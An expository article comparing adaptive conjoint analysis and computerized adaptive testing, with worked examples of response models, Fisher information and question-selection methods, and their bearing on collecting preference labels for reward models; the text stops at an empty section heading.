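# Adaptive conjoint analysis and computerized adaptive testing: lessons for collecting preference labels

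## How a questionnaire can adapt to the person answering

A questionnaire is adaptive when each new question depends on the person's earlier answers. Market researchers use adaptive conjoint analysis, an interview that estimates how much a buyer values each feature of a product from the buyer's judgements of whole products. Test makers use computerized adaptive testing, in which a computer picks harder or easier questions according to how the candidate is doing. Developers of language models, the software behind chatbots, face a related choice. People can compare only a small share of the answers a model could produce, so developers have to decide which comparisons to pay for.

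In *History of ACA*, Johnson (2001) describes how he developed adaptive conjoint analysis and gives the example of a shopper choosing between a $1,000 laptop that weighs 7 pounds and a $2,000 laptop that weighs 3 pounds. If she chooses the heavier one, saving four pounds is not worth $1,000 to her, and the next question might price the lighter one at $1,500. After enough such answers, the researcher can estimate her partworths, the values she attaches to each level of each feature. In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser and Toubia (2005) give the example of a laptop bag whose value rises by 10 points if it has a handle and by 20 points if its price is $70 instead of $100. Since 20 points correspond to $30, the handle is worth $15.

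In an example from Weiss's *Introduction to CAT*, the computer starts by assuming that the test candidate has average ability, which is zero on its scale. It asks a question of medium difficulty, and the candidate gets it wrong. The estimate drops to −1, so the computer asks an easier question. A correct answer raises the estimate to −0.5, and the third question is between the first two in difficulty. Test makers call these questions items, and the computer selects them from a collection called an item bank.

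Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the rater's example from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements on chatbot answers. The question was who the president of South Africa is. One model named Jacob Zuma, a former president. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

### The loop

Every adaptive procedure needs a response model, which is a formula for the probability of each possible answer given the quantity the researcher wants to know. It also needs a first estimate of that quantity. The procedure then chooses the question that looks most useful at the current estimate, asks it, and uses the answer to revise the estimate. It repeats these steps until a stopping rule is met.

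A test can adapt without a computer. Weiss points out that Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905 was fully adaptive, with a trained psychologist choosing and scoring the items by hand. Binet assigned an item to an age level if about half the children of that age answered it correctly. The examiner started at a best guess of the child's level, usually the child's own age, gave the items for that level and scored them immediately. The examiner then moved up a level if the child got some or most of them right, and down a level if the child got most of them wrong. The test ended when the examiner had found one level at which the child got every item right and another at which the child got every item wrong.

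Adaptive conjoint software takes its starting estimates of the partworths from a short opening section in which the shopper rates the features directly, then revises them with a regression formula. The revisions use metric paired questions, in which the shopper marks a point on a scale from strongly preferring the left product to strongly preferring the right one. Under the formula, which Hauser and Toubia reproduce, the partworths change in proportion to the gap between the actual answer and the predicted one. Suppose the current estimates for a handle and a logo are equal, so that the predicted answer is 0, and the shopper prefers the handle by 3 points. If this is the first pair, the handle's estimate rises by 1 and the logo's falls by 1. If the shopper gave the same answer to the same question again, each estimate would move by only 0.2, partly because the prediction is now closer and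 partly because the formula gives less weight to each new answer as answers accumulate.

An adaptive test's stopping rule depends on its purpose. If the test has to measure everyone equally well, it can run until the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a set value. It can stop sooner if it only has to decide who passes. In one of Weiss's examples, the pass mark is 1.0 and the test ends when the candidate's estimate plus one standard error (0.55 + 0.43) is 0.98, just below the pass mark. Collectors of chatbot comparisons mostly stop when the money for annotation runs out, and many of their methods pick a whole batch of comparisons at a time, so they adapt only after each batch.

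### Three response models and one curve

A preference label records which of two model answers a person preferred, or which one a second language model chose in the person's place. Developers collect labels because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They use the labels to train a reward model. As Liu and colleagues describe it, they often take an existing language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the whole model until the answers people preferred tend to receive the higher number. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has compared, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the labels directly. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization,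 still relies on the same assumption about how labels arise.

That assumption involves the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.73 at z = 1 and 0.90 at z = 2.2. The standard models for the shopper and the candidate use the same curve.

For the shopper, the justification comes from economics. McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) surveys models in which a product's utility is a systematic part plus a random part that represents variation in taste and perception. In the simplest version, the systematic part is a weighted sum of the product's features. The buyer chooses the product with the higher utility. If the random parts are independent and follow one particular distribution (McFadden calls it Weibull, though most people now call it Gumbel), the probability of choosing A over B is exactly σ of the difference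 between their systematic parts, which is the logit choice rule. If the random parts are normally distributed, the result is the probit rule, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) notes that the two rules usually produce very similar fitted models.

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that one competitor beats another. Each competitor i has a positive worth π_i, and i beats j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j), so a player of worth 3 beats a player of worth 1 three times in four. With λ = log π, this probability becomes σ(λ_i − λ_j), where σ is the logistic function. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley–Terry model* credits A. Springall with an extension that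 makes the log-worth a weighted sum of features, which gives the model the same form as the logit rule for two products. Reward models apply the Bradley–Terry model to answers, with the reward in place of the log-worth.

Test makers use item response theory, a family of models that give the chance of a correct answer from a person's ability and the item's properties. In the two-parameter version, that chance is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the logistic function, θ is ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A candidate whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a = 1 and 88% of the time if a = 2. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applies this version to language models as test takers. Tests with multiple-choice items often add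 a parameter for lucky guesses, so the chance of success no longer approaches zero at low ability.

| Setting | Chance of the answer | What is unknown | What is known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper picks product A over B | σ(β·(x_A − x_B)) | the partworths β | the features x of both products |
| Candidate answers an item correctly | σ(a(θ − b)) | the ability θ | the item's a and b, from earlier trials |
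| Rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 | σ(r_1 − r_2) | the parameters of the reward function r | the prompt and both answers |

The models are related by more than a shared curve. If every item has the same discrimination, then among candidates who got exactly one of two items right, which item they got right follows a Bradley–Terry model in the items' difficulties, because the candidates' abilities cancel out. David Andrich made the connection in 1978.

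The number of unknowns, however, differs enormously. A test of one skill estimates one number per candidate, and the laptop-bag study estimated ten partworths per shopper, one for each feature. A reward model that is linear in the language model's internal representation of an answer has one weight for every dimension of that representation. Liu and colleagues put the number of dimensions at 4,096 for the LLaMA 7B model and 12,288 for GPT-3, and in practice developers adjust the rest of the network as well. The shopper's partworths and the candidate's ability also describe one person, whereas the standard reward model pools labels from many raters and treats them all as if they shared one reward function.

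Pooling relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that odds multiply. If raters prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1. The pooled answers of raters with different tastes may well not fit this pattern. The logit rule has a related problem when a question offers more than two options. In McFadden's example, people who are indifferent between a pony and a bicycle are then offered a second bicycle in another colour. The rule predicts that a third will choose each option. Common sense suggests that half will choose the pony and a quarter each bicycle, because a new colour of bicycle won't change the minds of people who wanted a pony.

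Because all these formulas contain only differences between rewards, adding 100 to every reward changes none of the probabilities. A reward of 7 therefore has meaning only in comparison with another reward from the same model.

### How much one answer is worth

Statisticians measure the usefulness of a question by its Fisher information, which expresses how much one answer is expected to narrow the estimate of the unknown. For a choice between two options the derivation takes a few lines. Let x be the list of feature differences, A minus B, and β the unknown weights, so that p = σ(β·x) is the chance of choosing A. Let y be 1 if the person chooses A and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the answer is

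y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The slope of the logistic function at any point is σ(1 − σ), and with that the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to β simplifies to (y − p)x. Fisher information is the average of this derivative multiplied by its own transpose. The average of (y − p)² is just the variance of a coin that lands heads with probability p, which is p(1 − p). So the information in one comparison is

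I = p(1 − p) xx′.

Liu and colleagues give the same expression for reward models, with x as the difference between the internal representations of the two answers.

The first factor depends on how predictable the choice is. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9, so it takes nearly three comparisons at p = 0.9 to give as much information as one at p = 0.5 with the same x. At p = 0.99 the factor is about 0.01. If 99 raters in 100 would choose the response that names the correct president of South Africa, a label on that pair gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as a label on an evenly matched pair with equally large differences.

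A question can be uninformative even when the rater is equally likely to choose either option. If a rater sees two identical answers, p is exactly 0.5, but x = 0, so the information is zero. When two laptops differ only in price, p is 0.5 only if the prices are equal. As the price gap widens, x² at first grows faster than p(1 − p) shrinks, so the information increases. It peaks at the gap where the shopper picks the cheaper laptop about 92 times in 100.

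With two or more features, large differences can offset each other, as in Johnson's example. If price is measured in thousands of dollars and weight in pounds, subtracting the expensive laptop's values from the cheap one's gives x = (−1, 4). The matrix xx′ has the rows (1, −4) and (−4, 16). Its determinant is zero because a single answer gives information only about how the shopper trades $1,000 against four pounds, not about how strongly they feel about either. A second question with a different trade-off, such as $500 against one pound, removes the ambiguity. Information from separate answers adds up, and when the questions are fixed in advance, the inverse of the total approximates the variances and covariances of the estimates.

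For a test item, the derivative of a(θ − b) with respect to ability θ is a, so the information is a²p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of a²/4 when difficulty b equals ability. The test maker can move p towards one half by picking an item of a different difficulty, without giving up any discrimination. With a pair of products or answers, this isn't possible because whatever changes p also changes x. Weiss and Şahin (2024) report in *Computerized Adaptive Testing* that adaptive tests can be at least 50% shorter than conventional ones with no loss of precision. In one extreme case, a psychiatric questionnaire of 616 items shrank to an average of 30, which took patients 22 minutes instead of 115, and the short scores correlated at 0.93 with the full ones.

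The factor p(1 − p) in the formula applies only to plain choices. For a metric question whose errors have a constant variance s², the information is xx′/s², so matching the products evenly does not increase it. The value of p also depends on the weights the researcher is trying to estimate, so any calculation during the interview has to use the current estimates. For reward models, the formula also treats the reward as locally linear, and Liu and colleagues write that nobody has fully studied how accurate this approximation is for a deep network.

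### A short chronology

Wainer (2000) recounts in *CATs* that, for most of the twentieth century, testing organisations preferred one fixed paper test for everybody to Binet's approach, because it cost much less than an examiner for each child. In 1970 and 1971, Frederic Lord worked out the theory of a test that could be given on a mass scale and still be tailored to each person. In 1973, Weiss proposed a computer version of Binet's procedure that moved up or down in difficulty after every item.

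The US armed forces paid for much of the early research on adaptive testing, which began in about 1970, according to Sands, Waters and McBride's *Computerized Adaptive Testing* (1996). A joint project to make the military entrance test, the ASVAB, adaptive began in 1979, and the adaptive version reached every entrance processing station in 1996–1997. It was the first large-scale adaptive test battery in a high-stakes setting, according to the Official ASVAB website, though the US licensing examinations for nurses became adaptive in April 1994. Wainer counted a few hundred adaptive tests across four large programmes in 1990 and more than a million in 1999, but judged that the method worked better in theory than in practice, at a much higher price to the candidate. Adaptive testing has kept spreading. The reading and listening sections of the TOEFL English test adopted a format that adjusts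 midway through each section, as Agrawal explains in *TOEFL iBT Updates Coming January 2026*. ETS, which runs the test, set the start for January 21, 2026.

Conjoint analysis became adaptive because its early questionnaires exhausted respondents. Johnson's first study, in 1970, had people rank the cells of 42 tables, each crossing two of 28 product features. Many ranked row by row or column by column, which defeated the purpose of measuring trade-offs. In the mid-1970s he and a colleague, Frank Goode, replaced the tables with pairs selected by a computer for a study of recruiting incentives, where the client was again a branch of the US military. By the end of the decade an Apple II could update the partworths within a second or two of each answer, and one respondent compared the interview to a game of chess.

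Johnson's company, Sawtooth Software, released the program as Adaptive Conjoint Analysis in 1985. According to *A Short History of Conjoint Analysis* (2010), commercial software opened the field to ordinary researchers that year. Sawtooth Software's *What Is Adaptive Conjoint Analysis?* describes the program's method as the most widely used conjoint technique of the 1990s. It has since lost ground to methods in which people simply choose among options. The company improved the estimation and scaling over five versions, but Hauser and Toubia found in 2005 that the program still used the Apple II version's rule for selecting questions.

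Preference labels became a central part of language-model training with systems such as OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. From 2023 onwards, statisticians began applying the theory of optimal experimental design to choosing which answers to compare. In 2025, Hofmann and colleagues used adaptive testing to evaluate language models during their training. With a fiftieth of the items, it gave more valid and steadier scores than random selection did on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge.

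## How adaptive conjoint methods choose the next question

Four features with four levels each give 256 possible products and 32,640 possible pairs, but a shopper will answer perhaps 20 questions before losing patience. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing the questions. They test the rules on simulated shoppers, whose partworths they set themselves, and on real shoppers, whose later choices they try to predict. Most of the tests come from the people who devised the method being tested or from the company that sells it.

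### Adaptive Conjoint Analysis

Johnson's program first has the shopper rate how desirable each level of a feature is, and how much it matters to get the feature's best level instead of its worst. *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences* (Netzer and Srinivasan, 2011) gives the formula that turns these ratings into starting partworths. The program rescales desirability to run from 0 for each feature's worst level to 10 for its best, and rescales the importances to add up to 100. A level's partworth is its desirability times the feature's importance, divided by 10. If price has an importance of 20 and $300 has a rescaled desirability of 6, then $300 starts with a partworth of 12.

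These ratings are quick to collect but crude, since a shopper can call every feature important. In the metric pairs that follow, she has to trade one feature against another. Each pair shows two partly described products, and she answers on a nine-point scale. The program looks for pairs whose current estimated values are nearly equal, which is called utility balance, and tries to vary the features independently of one another. For an interview with 21 pairs, Sawtooth Software recommended that the first 10 differ on two features and the other 11 on three.

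After each answer the program revises the partworths by least squares. If b⁰ is the list of starting partworths, x the feature differences in a pair and r the shopper's answer, the new partworths b are the ones that minimise

Σ(b − b⁰)² + Σ(r − b·x)².

The first sum is over the partworths and grows as they move away from her own ratings, while the second is over the pairs and grows as the predictions get further from her answers. In the example of the handle and the logo, n identical answers of 3 points in the handle's favour give an estimate of 3n/(1 + 2n) for the handle and −3n/(1 + 2n) for the logo. As n grows, these estimates approach 1.5 and −1.5, where the predicted gap would equal the 3 points she reported.

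The reason for balancing the pairs is unclear. An even match adds no information to a metric answer, and Hauser and Toubia found that balancing can bias the estimates.

### Polyhedral methods

*Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) proposed a method for plain choices that treats each answer as ruling out some partworths. The remaining partworths form a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides, and the method chooses the next question to shrink it as fast as possible.

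With two features, the shape can be drawn as a flat figure. If a shopper values a handle and a logo at between $0 and $40 each, the possible values form a square, with the handle's value on the horizontal axis and the logo's on the vertical axis. Each point in the square is a pair of values the shopper might have. In this example, the shopper's actual values, which the researcher does not know, are $25 for the handle and $10 for the logo.

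The computer offers her a bag with a handle or a bag with a logo, at the same price. She takes the handle, which rules out every point above the diagonal from bottom left to top right and leaves a triangle. Next, the computer offers a plain bag, or one with both features for $40 more. Both features together are worth only $35 to her, so she takes the plain bag. The points where the two values add up to $40 form a line from the middle of the diagonal to the bottom right corner. This line halves the triangle, and her choice leaves the half nearer the bottom left. Finally, the computer offers a handle for $20. She accepts, which leaves only the points to the right of $20, so after three answers an eighth of the original area remains.

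The computer uses the analytic centre as its running estimate. This is the point with the largest geometric mean of distances to the sides, which in a triangle is the average of the three corners. Here the estimate is $26.67 for the handle and $6.67 for the logo, which is already fairly close.

These questions work well partly because each one cuts through the middle of the remaining area, so either answer removes about half of it. Offering a handle for $2 would probably remove very little, because almost anyone would accept. Each question also cuts across the area's longest direction. Before the last question, offering the logo for $6 would have halved the area about equally well, but a refusal would have left the handle's value anywhere from $0 to $40.

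In a real study, the polyhedron has too many dimensions to draw, and finding the longest line inside it would take too long between questions. Toubia and colleagues therefore approximate it by an ellipsoid around its analytic centre, because an ellipsoid's axes are easy to compute. For a question with four products, the computer takes the two longest axes and finds the four points where they meet the polyhedron's surface. Each point represents a shopper with particular tastes. The computer then works out which product each shopper would like best on a budget, using the current estimates as the prices of the features. This makes the four products about equally attractive to a shopper at the centre. Few real shoppers are exactly at the centre, so most will have a clear favourite.

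#### What one wrong answer does

Suppose the shopper misreads the second question and takes the bag with both features for $40 more. The computer now keeps only the points where the two values add up to at least $40, which excludes hers. No later answer can restore it, so even if she answers every remaining question correctly, the estimate can get no closer to her true values than the nearest remaining point, which has the handle at $27.50 and the logo at $12.50.

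The 2004 simulations show how much this matters. Toubia and colleagues generated 1,000 shoppers per condition and gave each shopper 16 questions, each with four products. They compared polyhedral questions with random ones, a fixed set designed as if nobody had any preferences, and a customized set, which is the same for everyone but tuned to average partworths from a pretest. They estimated the partworths using both the analytic centre, which uses only the shopper's own answers, and hierarchical Bayes. Hierarchical Bayes estimates everyone's partworths together and pulls each person's towards the population average, more strongly where that person's answers provide little information. The table gives the errors under hierarchical Bayes, as a fraction of the average size of a partworth.

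| Simulated shoppers | Random | Fixed | Customized | Polyhedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers, similar tastes | 0.446 | 0.692 | 0.769 | 0.418 |
| Accurate answers, varied tastes | 0.595 | 0.815 | 0.611 | 0.570 |
| Noisy answers, similar tastes | 1.027 | 0.964 | 1.018 | 1.033 |
| Noisy answers, varied tastes | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.883 | 0.928 |

When answers were accurate, adaptation helped, but mainly compared with fixed questions. Its error was only 4% to 6% lower than that of random questions. When answers were noisy, the polyhedral questions had the largest error of the four types. In one noisy condition, where tastes varied, their error fell to 0.880 when the researchers used the analytic centre instead of hierarchical Bayes, which was about as good as the best hierarchical Bayes result.

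Toubia and colleagues also used the method to help a business school redesign its executive programmes. The 354 respondents each answered 12 questions about programmes with eight features, and 95% of those who started this part finished it. The questions divided the respondents' possible partworths about as evenly as they should in theory. But the school needed a single design for everyone, so the study had no comparison group and shows only that the method works in practice. The analytic centre reproduced every answer the respondents gave, but the method guarantees this.

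#### The probabilistic repair

Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, dealt with wrong answers by letting each answer lower the probability of the partworths it contradicts instead of deleting them. They assume that a shopper picks the product she truly values most with some fixed probability c, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. If a question has J products and divides the shape evenly, the computer gives a weight of

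w = (Jc − 1)/(J − 1)

to taking the answer at face value, and 1 − w to ignoring it.

With two bags and c = 0.8, w is 0.6. After the shopper's mistake, the wrong half of the triangle gets all of that 0.6 and half of the remaining 0.4, for a total probability of 0.8. The half that contains the truth gets the other 0.2. If she then answered the same question correctly twice, the probability of the true half would rise to 0.5 and then to 0.8. When c = 1, w is also 1, and the method is the same as the 2004 one.

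This method takes more computing time because any earlier answer might be wrong, so the computer has to consider every combination of answers to accept and answers to ignore. Sixteen answers give 65,536 combinations. In the field, the program worked through the most heavily weighted combinations until a second had passed. The method also needs a value for c, which the researchers took from a pretest, but the accuracy of the estimates hardly changed over a wide range of values.

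In new simulations with eight questions, the repair helped when shoppers had similar tastes and gave noisy answers, the condition that had been hardest for the original method. Under hierarchical Bayes, the error fell from 0.630 to 0.612, and to 0.595 in the full version, which also started from a rough estimate of the population's partworths. Fixed and customized questions had errors of 0.604 and 0.597, so the repaired method only matched them. When answers were accurate and tastes varied, the full version had an error of 0.448, against 0.497 for the original method and 0.514 for customized questions. These results are somewhat optimistic, since the simulations supplied the population averages that a real researcher would have to estimate.

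The field test was about wine, and whether drinkers would accept screw caps. Toubia and colleagues recruited 2,255 subscribers to wine newsletters in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each respondent answered two sets of questions designed by different methods, then ranked six cases of wine, with a 1 in 200 chance of winning one. (Australian law ruled out the prize for the Australians.) The researchers correlated each person's ranking with the ranking that their method predicted:

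| Comparison | Adaptive questions | Non-adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original polyhedral and fixed, Australia and New Zealand | 0.468 | 0.430 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral and customized, Australia and New Zealand | 0.483 | 0.449 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral and customized, United States | 0.300 | 0.293 |

These gains are small, and across all the panels they just missed significance at the usual 5% level (p < 0.07 for the original method and p < 0.06 for the probabilistic one). How the partworths were estimated mattered more. Averaged over all the question designs, the correlation was 0.411 with hierarchical Bayes and 0.350 with the original analytic centre. Still, the choice of questions could affect a business decision. Among Americans buying expensive wine, the estimated market share for screw-capped bottles with a $10 discount was 44.3% with the customized questions and 39.8%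 with the polyhedral ones.

### Adaptive choice-based conjoint

By 2007 the most widely used technique was choice-based conjoint, in which shoppers pick from product sets that the researcher fixes in advance. In *A New Approach to Adaptive CBC*, Johnson and Orme (2007) report that they had taken part in three attempts to make it adaptive through utility balance, without consistent success. They came to suspect that shoppers were not weighing all the features, although the response model assumes they do. In a laptop questionnaire with 37 feature levels, three or fewer levels were enough to account for all of a respondent's choices in 80% of cases. Johnson and Orme caution, however, that two levels were also enough to account for every choice made by a simulated shopper who did weigh all the features.

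Their new method, which Sawtooth Software sells as Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint (ACBC), adapts to the shopper's rules of thumb rather than choosing questions to maximise information. It has three main stages.

The shopper begins by building her own product, choosing a level for each feature and seeing what each upgrade costs. The program then generates a pool of similar products (40 in the laptop study) by randomly changing two to four features of her design. It uses the other levels about equally often across the pool. To price each product, it adds up the prices of the parts and shifts the total by a random percentage. Without that shift, price would rise and fall with quality, and the analyst could not separate their effects. Building a product first may anchor the shopper's later answers to that product.

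In the screening stage, she sees a few of these products at a time and marks each one as a possibility or not. The program looks for patterns in her answers. If she has accepted only Dell laptops, it asks whether Dell is a must-have. If she has turned down every laptop with the smallest memory, it asks whether that memory is unacceptable. She can confirm only one rule at a time, and the rule must fit her earlier answers. These limits exist because people who took Adaptive Conjoint Analysis interviews were quick to call a level unacceptable when they probably just disliked it. Once she confirms a rule, the program replaces any products she hasn't seen yet that break it with new ones that follow it.

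The products she marked as possibilities then enter a tournament. She picks the best of three at a time, and the winners are compared in later rounds, so it takes about ten questions to narrow 20 products to one. Because these products all have her must-haves, she has to choose between them on the features that matter to her next. A standard questionnaire might never measure those preferences, since a shopper who insists on Dell can answer most of its questions by looking at the brand.

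To estimate the partworths, the analyst treats all of the respondent's answers as choices. Each feature of the product she built is a choice among levels, each screened product is a choice between that product and a threshold of acceptability, and the tournament consists of choices between products. The analyst then fits a single logit model to all three stages using hierarchical Bayes. The simplest version assumes that people are equally error-prone in every stage, although they make fewer errors when building their own product.

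Sawtooth Software's *The Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint (ACBC) Technical Paper* (2014) concedes that these questions are inferior by traditional design criteria. Varying all the features independently would give more information per answer if people answered according to the logit rule. The company relies on the assumption that shoppers answer more carefully when the products are close to what they want.

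#### Evidence from the vendor

Johnson and Orme randomly assigned about 600 people to an adaptive or a standard interview about laptops. Both groups also answered four holdout questions, which the researchers used only to test the predictions from each interview. In the first three, people chose among four laptops, and the two interviews predicted their choices about equally well (55.7% for the adaptive interview and 57.0% for the standard one). In the fourth, each person chose among the laptops they had picked in the first three. The adaptive interview predicted 60.8% of these choices and the standard one 50.0%.

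Before collecting the data, Johnson and Orme expected an advantage on the fourth question, because the options that won earlier questions tend to share the features a shopper insists on. If buyers narrow the field and then deliberate, that question resembles a purchase more closely than the other three do, which would make it a better test. But the adaptive interview took 11.6 minutes and the standard one 5.4, so some of the gain may come from asking people more.

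Sawtooth Software doubts that extra questions explain the result, since a review of 35 commercial studies had found little improvement beyond 10 to 15 choice questions. A study of house purchases with about 1,200 people gave a similar advantage on the custom question, 44% to 37%. In a study of fast-food drive-throughs, the company lengthened the standard interview to 24 questions, so that it took slightly longer than the adaptive one. The two methods tied, with average errors of 2.02 and 2.04 percentage points in predicted market shares. However, that study had only four features, and the company recommends the adaptive method for five or more, so the tie does not show that interview time explains all of the adaptive method's advantage.

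#### Evidence from outside the company

*Comparing results of CBC and ACBC with real product selection* (Chapman and Alford, 2014) used a harder test, comparing adaptive and non-adaptive conjoint interviews against actual market data for a line of computer accessories. Every respondent completed both interviews. For a portfolio of four products, the adaptive interview's error was 15% to 25% lower. Sawtooth Software published the paper in its own research series, though Chapman worked at Microsoft.

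Another way to improve a conjoint study is to make it incentive-aligned, which means that participants may actually receive a product they choose and pay for it out of their reward. Four experiments with about 1,150 participants, independent of the vendor, compared this with adaptive interviewing and then combined the two. The products were pizza menus, PlayStation bundles, food processors and fitness trackers. In the food-processor experiment, participants had a 1 in 30 chance of winning, and the researchers tried to predict their choices from sets of six or ten machines. The average shares of correct predictions were:

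| Interview | Hypothetical choices | Incentive-aligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| Standard choice-based conjoint | 22.5% | 32.4% |
| Adaptive choice-based conjoint | 37.6% | 45.7% |

Incentive alignment and adaptive questioning each helped on their own, and combining them helped more than using either alone. The results of the pizza experiment, which rewarded every participant, were consistent with this. After the incentive-aligned standard interview, the models assigned an average probability of 17% to the menu the participant actually chose. The average was 25% after the hypothetical adaptive interview and 35% after the incentive-aligned adaptive one. Random guessing among the 16 menus would have given 6%. Across the experiments that compared them, the incentive-aligned standard interview and the hypothetical adaptive interview did not differ reliably.

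They did differ in what they implied about prices. For the food processors, the median price at which a participant would still buy averaged €357 in the incentive-aligned standard interview and €193 in the hypothetical adaptive one. Adding incentives to the adaptive interview brought it down to €169. Two methods can therefore predict choices about equally well but lead a manufacturer to set very different prices. We can't tell from the experiments which part of the adaptive interview accounts for its benefits, because it takes longer, varies the type of question and sets prices differently from a standard one.

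### Adaptive self-explication

Netzer and Srinivasan went back to asking people directly how important each feature is. A shopper who rates features can call them all important, and dividing 100 points among a dozen features is too hard. Their method has her divide 100 points between two features at a time, and chooses each pair based on her earlier answers. It is practical for products with many features, where comparing whole products becomes exhausting.

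The shopper first rates the levels of each feature and ranks the features by importance. She then divides points between the top and bottom features, the top and middle ones, and the middle and bottom ones. A split of 75 to 25 means that the first feature matters three times as much as the second. These ratios may be inconsistent. If A is three times as important to her as B, and B twice as important as C, then A should be six times as important as C, but her answer might imply four. The method takes logarithms, which turn the ratios into differences, and fits them by least squares. Here, A comes out at about 4.6 times C. The size of such disagreements is a measure of her consistency and is used to calculate a standard error for each importance.

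For the features that it hasn't asked about, the program draws a straight line between the nearest two that it has. The ranking limits how wrong that line can be, since every feature in between must be no more important than the upper one and no less important than the lower one. The largest possible total error in a gap is

(importance at the top − importance at the bottom) × (number of features in between) / 2.

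The program asks its next questions about the gap with the largest possible total error. For one respondent who was judging cameras with 12 features, resolution ranked first at 21.36, battery life was in the middle at 8.48, and video clips ranked last at 0.70. The errors for the four features between resolution and battery life could total 25.8, and those for the five between battery life and video clips could total 19.5. The program therefore chose price, from the middle of the upper gap, and asked the respondent to compare it with resolution and with battery life. The lower gap then had the largest possible error, so the program turned to it next.

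Netzer and Srinivasan tested the method by randomly assigning about 150 people to adaptive self-explication, Adaptive Conjoint Analysis or a polyhedral method that uses metric pairs. Everyone also ranked two sets of four cameras. Adaptive self-explication predicted the favourite in 61% of the sets, a relative improvement of 35% to 52% over the alternatives. This implies that the alternatives were right in about 40% to 45% of the sets, compared with 25% for guessing.

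In the same experiment, the 21 adaptive pairs did not measurably improve the predictions of either older method. Both methods began with the usual ratings of levels and importances, and Netzer and Srinivasan found that those ratings alone predicted at least as well as the full interviews. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but an earlier study by Srinivasan and Chan Su Park had produced similar evidence.

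These results don't prove that adaptation made the new method better, because the method also asks a different kind of question. A second experiment, with laptops described by 14 features, separated the two effects by comparing adaptive self-explication with a version in which people divided points between pairs of features chosen in advance. The adaptive version predicted choices significantly better.

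### Bayesian designs from economics

To measure how people feel about risk and delay, economists usually give them long lists of choices between gambles or between payments on different dates. *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, by Toubia, Eric Johnson and colleagues, presents a method called DEEP that adapts these choices to each person. DEEP estimates the parameters of a psychological model rather than partworths.

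For delayed payments, the model values an amount x that arrives after t days at

x · β · e^(−rt),

where r is a daily discount rate and β is an extra penalty for anything that isn't immediate. Money paid today keeps its full value. A person with β = 0.9 and r = 0.005 values $120 in 30 days at about $93, so she would rather have $100 now. Someone with the same r but β = 1 values the later payment at $103 and would wait. The choice thus helps to tell these two people apart. If both payments move 30 days further into the future, β reduces them equally and drops out of the comparison, and both people prefer the $120. That second choice tells the researcher about r alone. For gambles, the model has three unknowns: how strongly the person dislikes losses, how quickly extra money loses its appeal, and how far she distorts probabilities.

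Toubia and colleagues assume that people choose by a logistic rule, so they allow for mistakes from the start. After each answer, DEEP selects the question that should add the most information given the person's answers so far. Calculating this during an interview would be slow, so the researchers work out every possible path beforehand and store the results in a table. Ten questions with two options each would need 1,023 entries. At the end, the researchers use hierarchical Bayes to estimate everyone's parameters together.

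DEEP's inventors compared it online with a standard list of choices. For risk preferences, DEEP predicted what people would pay for new gambles significantly more accurately than the list did, and took about the same time. For preferences about delay, it predicted equally well and took significantly less time. Each questionnaire lasted about three minutes on average. Most of the methods above were also tested by their inventors.

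Economists including Stephanie Wang and Colin Camerer developed DOSE (Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation). According to Toubia and colleagues, the 2010 version restricts each parameter to a limited number of values, ten in one of its studies. The program assigns a probability to every combination of values and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each answer. It then picks the question whose answer should change them the most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another.

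Suppose, for example, that a person weighs losses either the same as gains or twice as much, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. A researcher offers her a coin toss in which she wins $15 or loses $10. The toss is worth $2.50 to her on average if losses weigh the same, and −$2.50 if they weigh double. Under a logistic rule that works in dollars, she accepts with a probability of 92% in the first case and 8% in the second, so if she accepts, the probability that losses weigh the same rises from 50% to 92%. If the prize were $25 instead, both kinds of person would nearly always accept, and her acceptance would raise that probability only to 52%. A refusal would show that losses almost certainly weigh double, but it would happen only about four times in 100. The researcher learns far more on average from the $15 toss, so DOSE would choose it.

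In simulations by its developers, DOSE produced estimates roughly twice as accurate as those from established methods. Its developers have also used it in a survey of 2,000 people in the United States.

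## How adaptive tests choose and score questions

In a conjoint interview, the researcher knows each product's features but not how hard it will be for this shopper to choose. An adaptive test uses a bank of items that many people have already answered, so the test maker knows each item's properties, such as its difficulty, before the test begins. Only the candidate's ability remains to be estimated, and the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

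### The item bank

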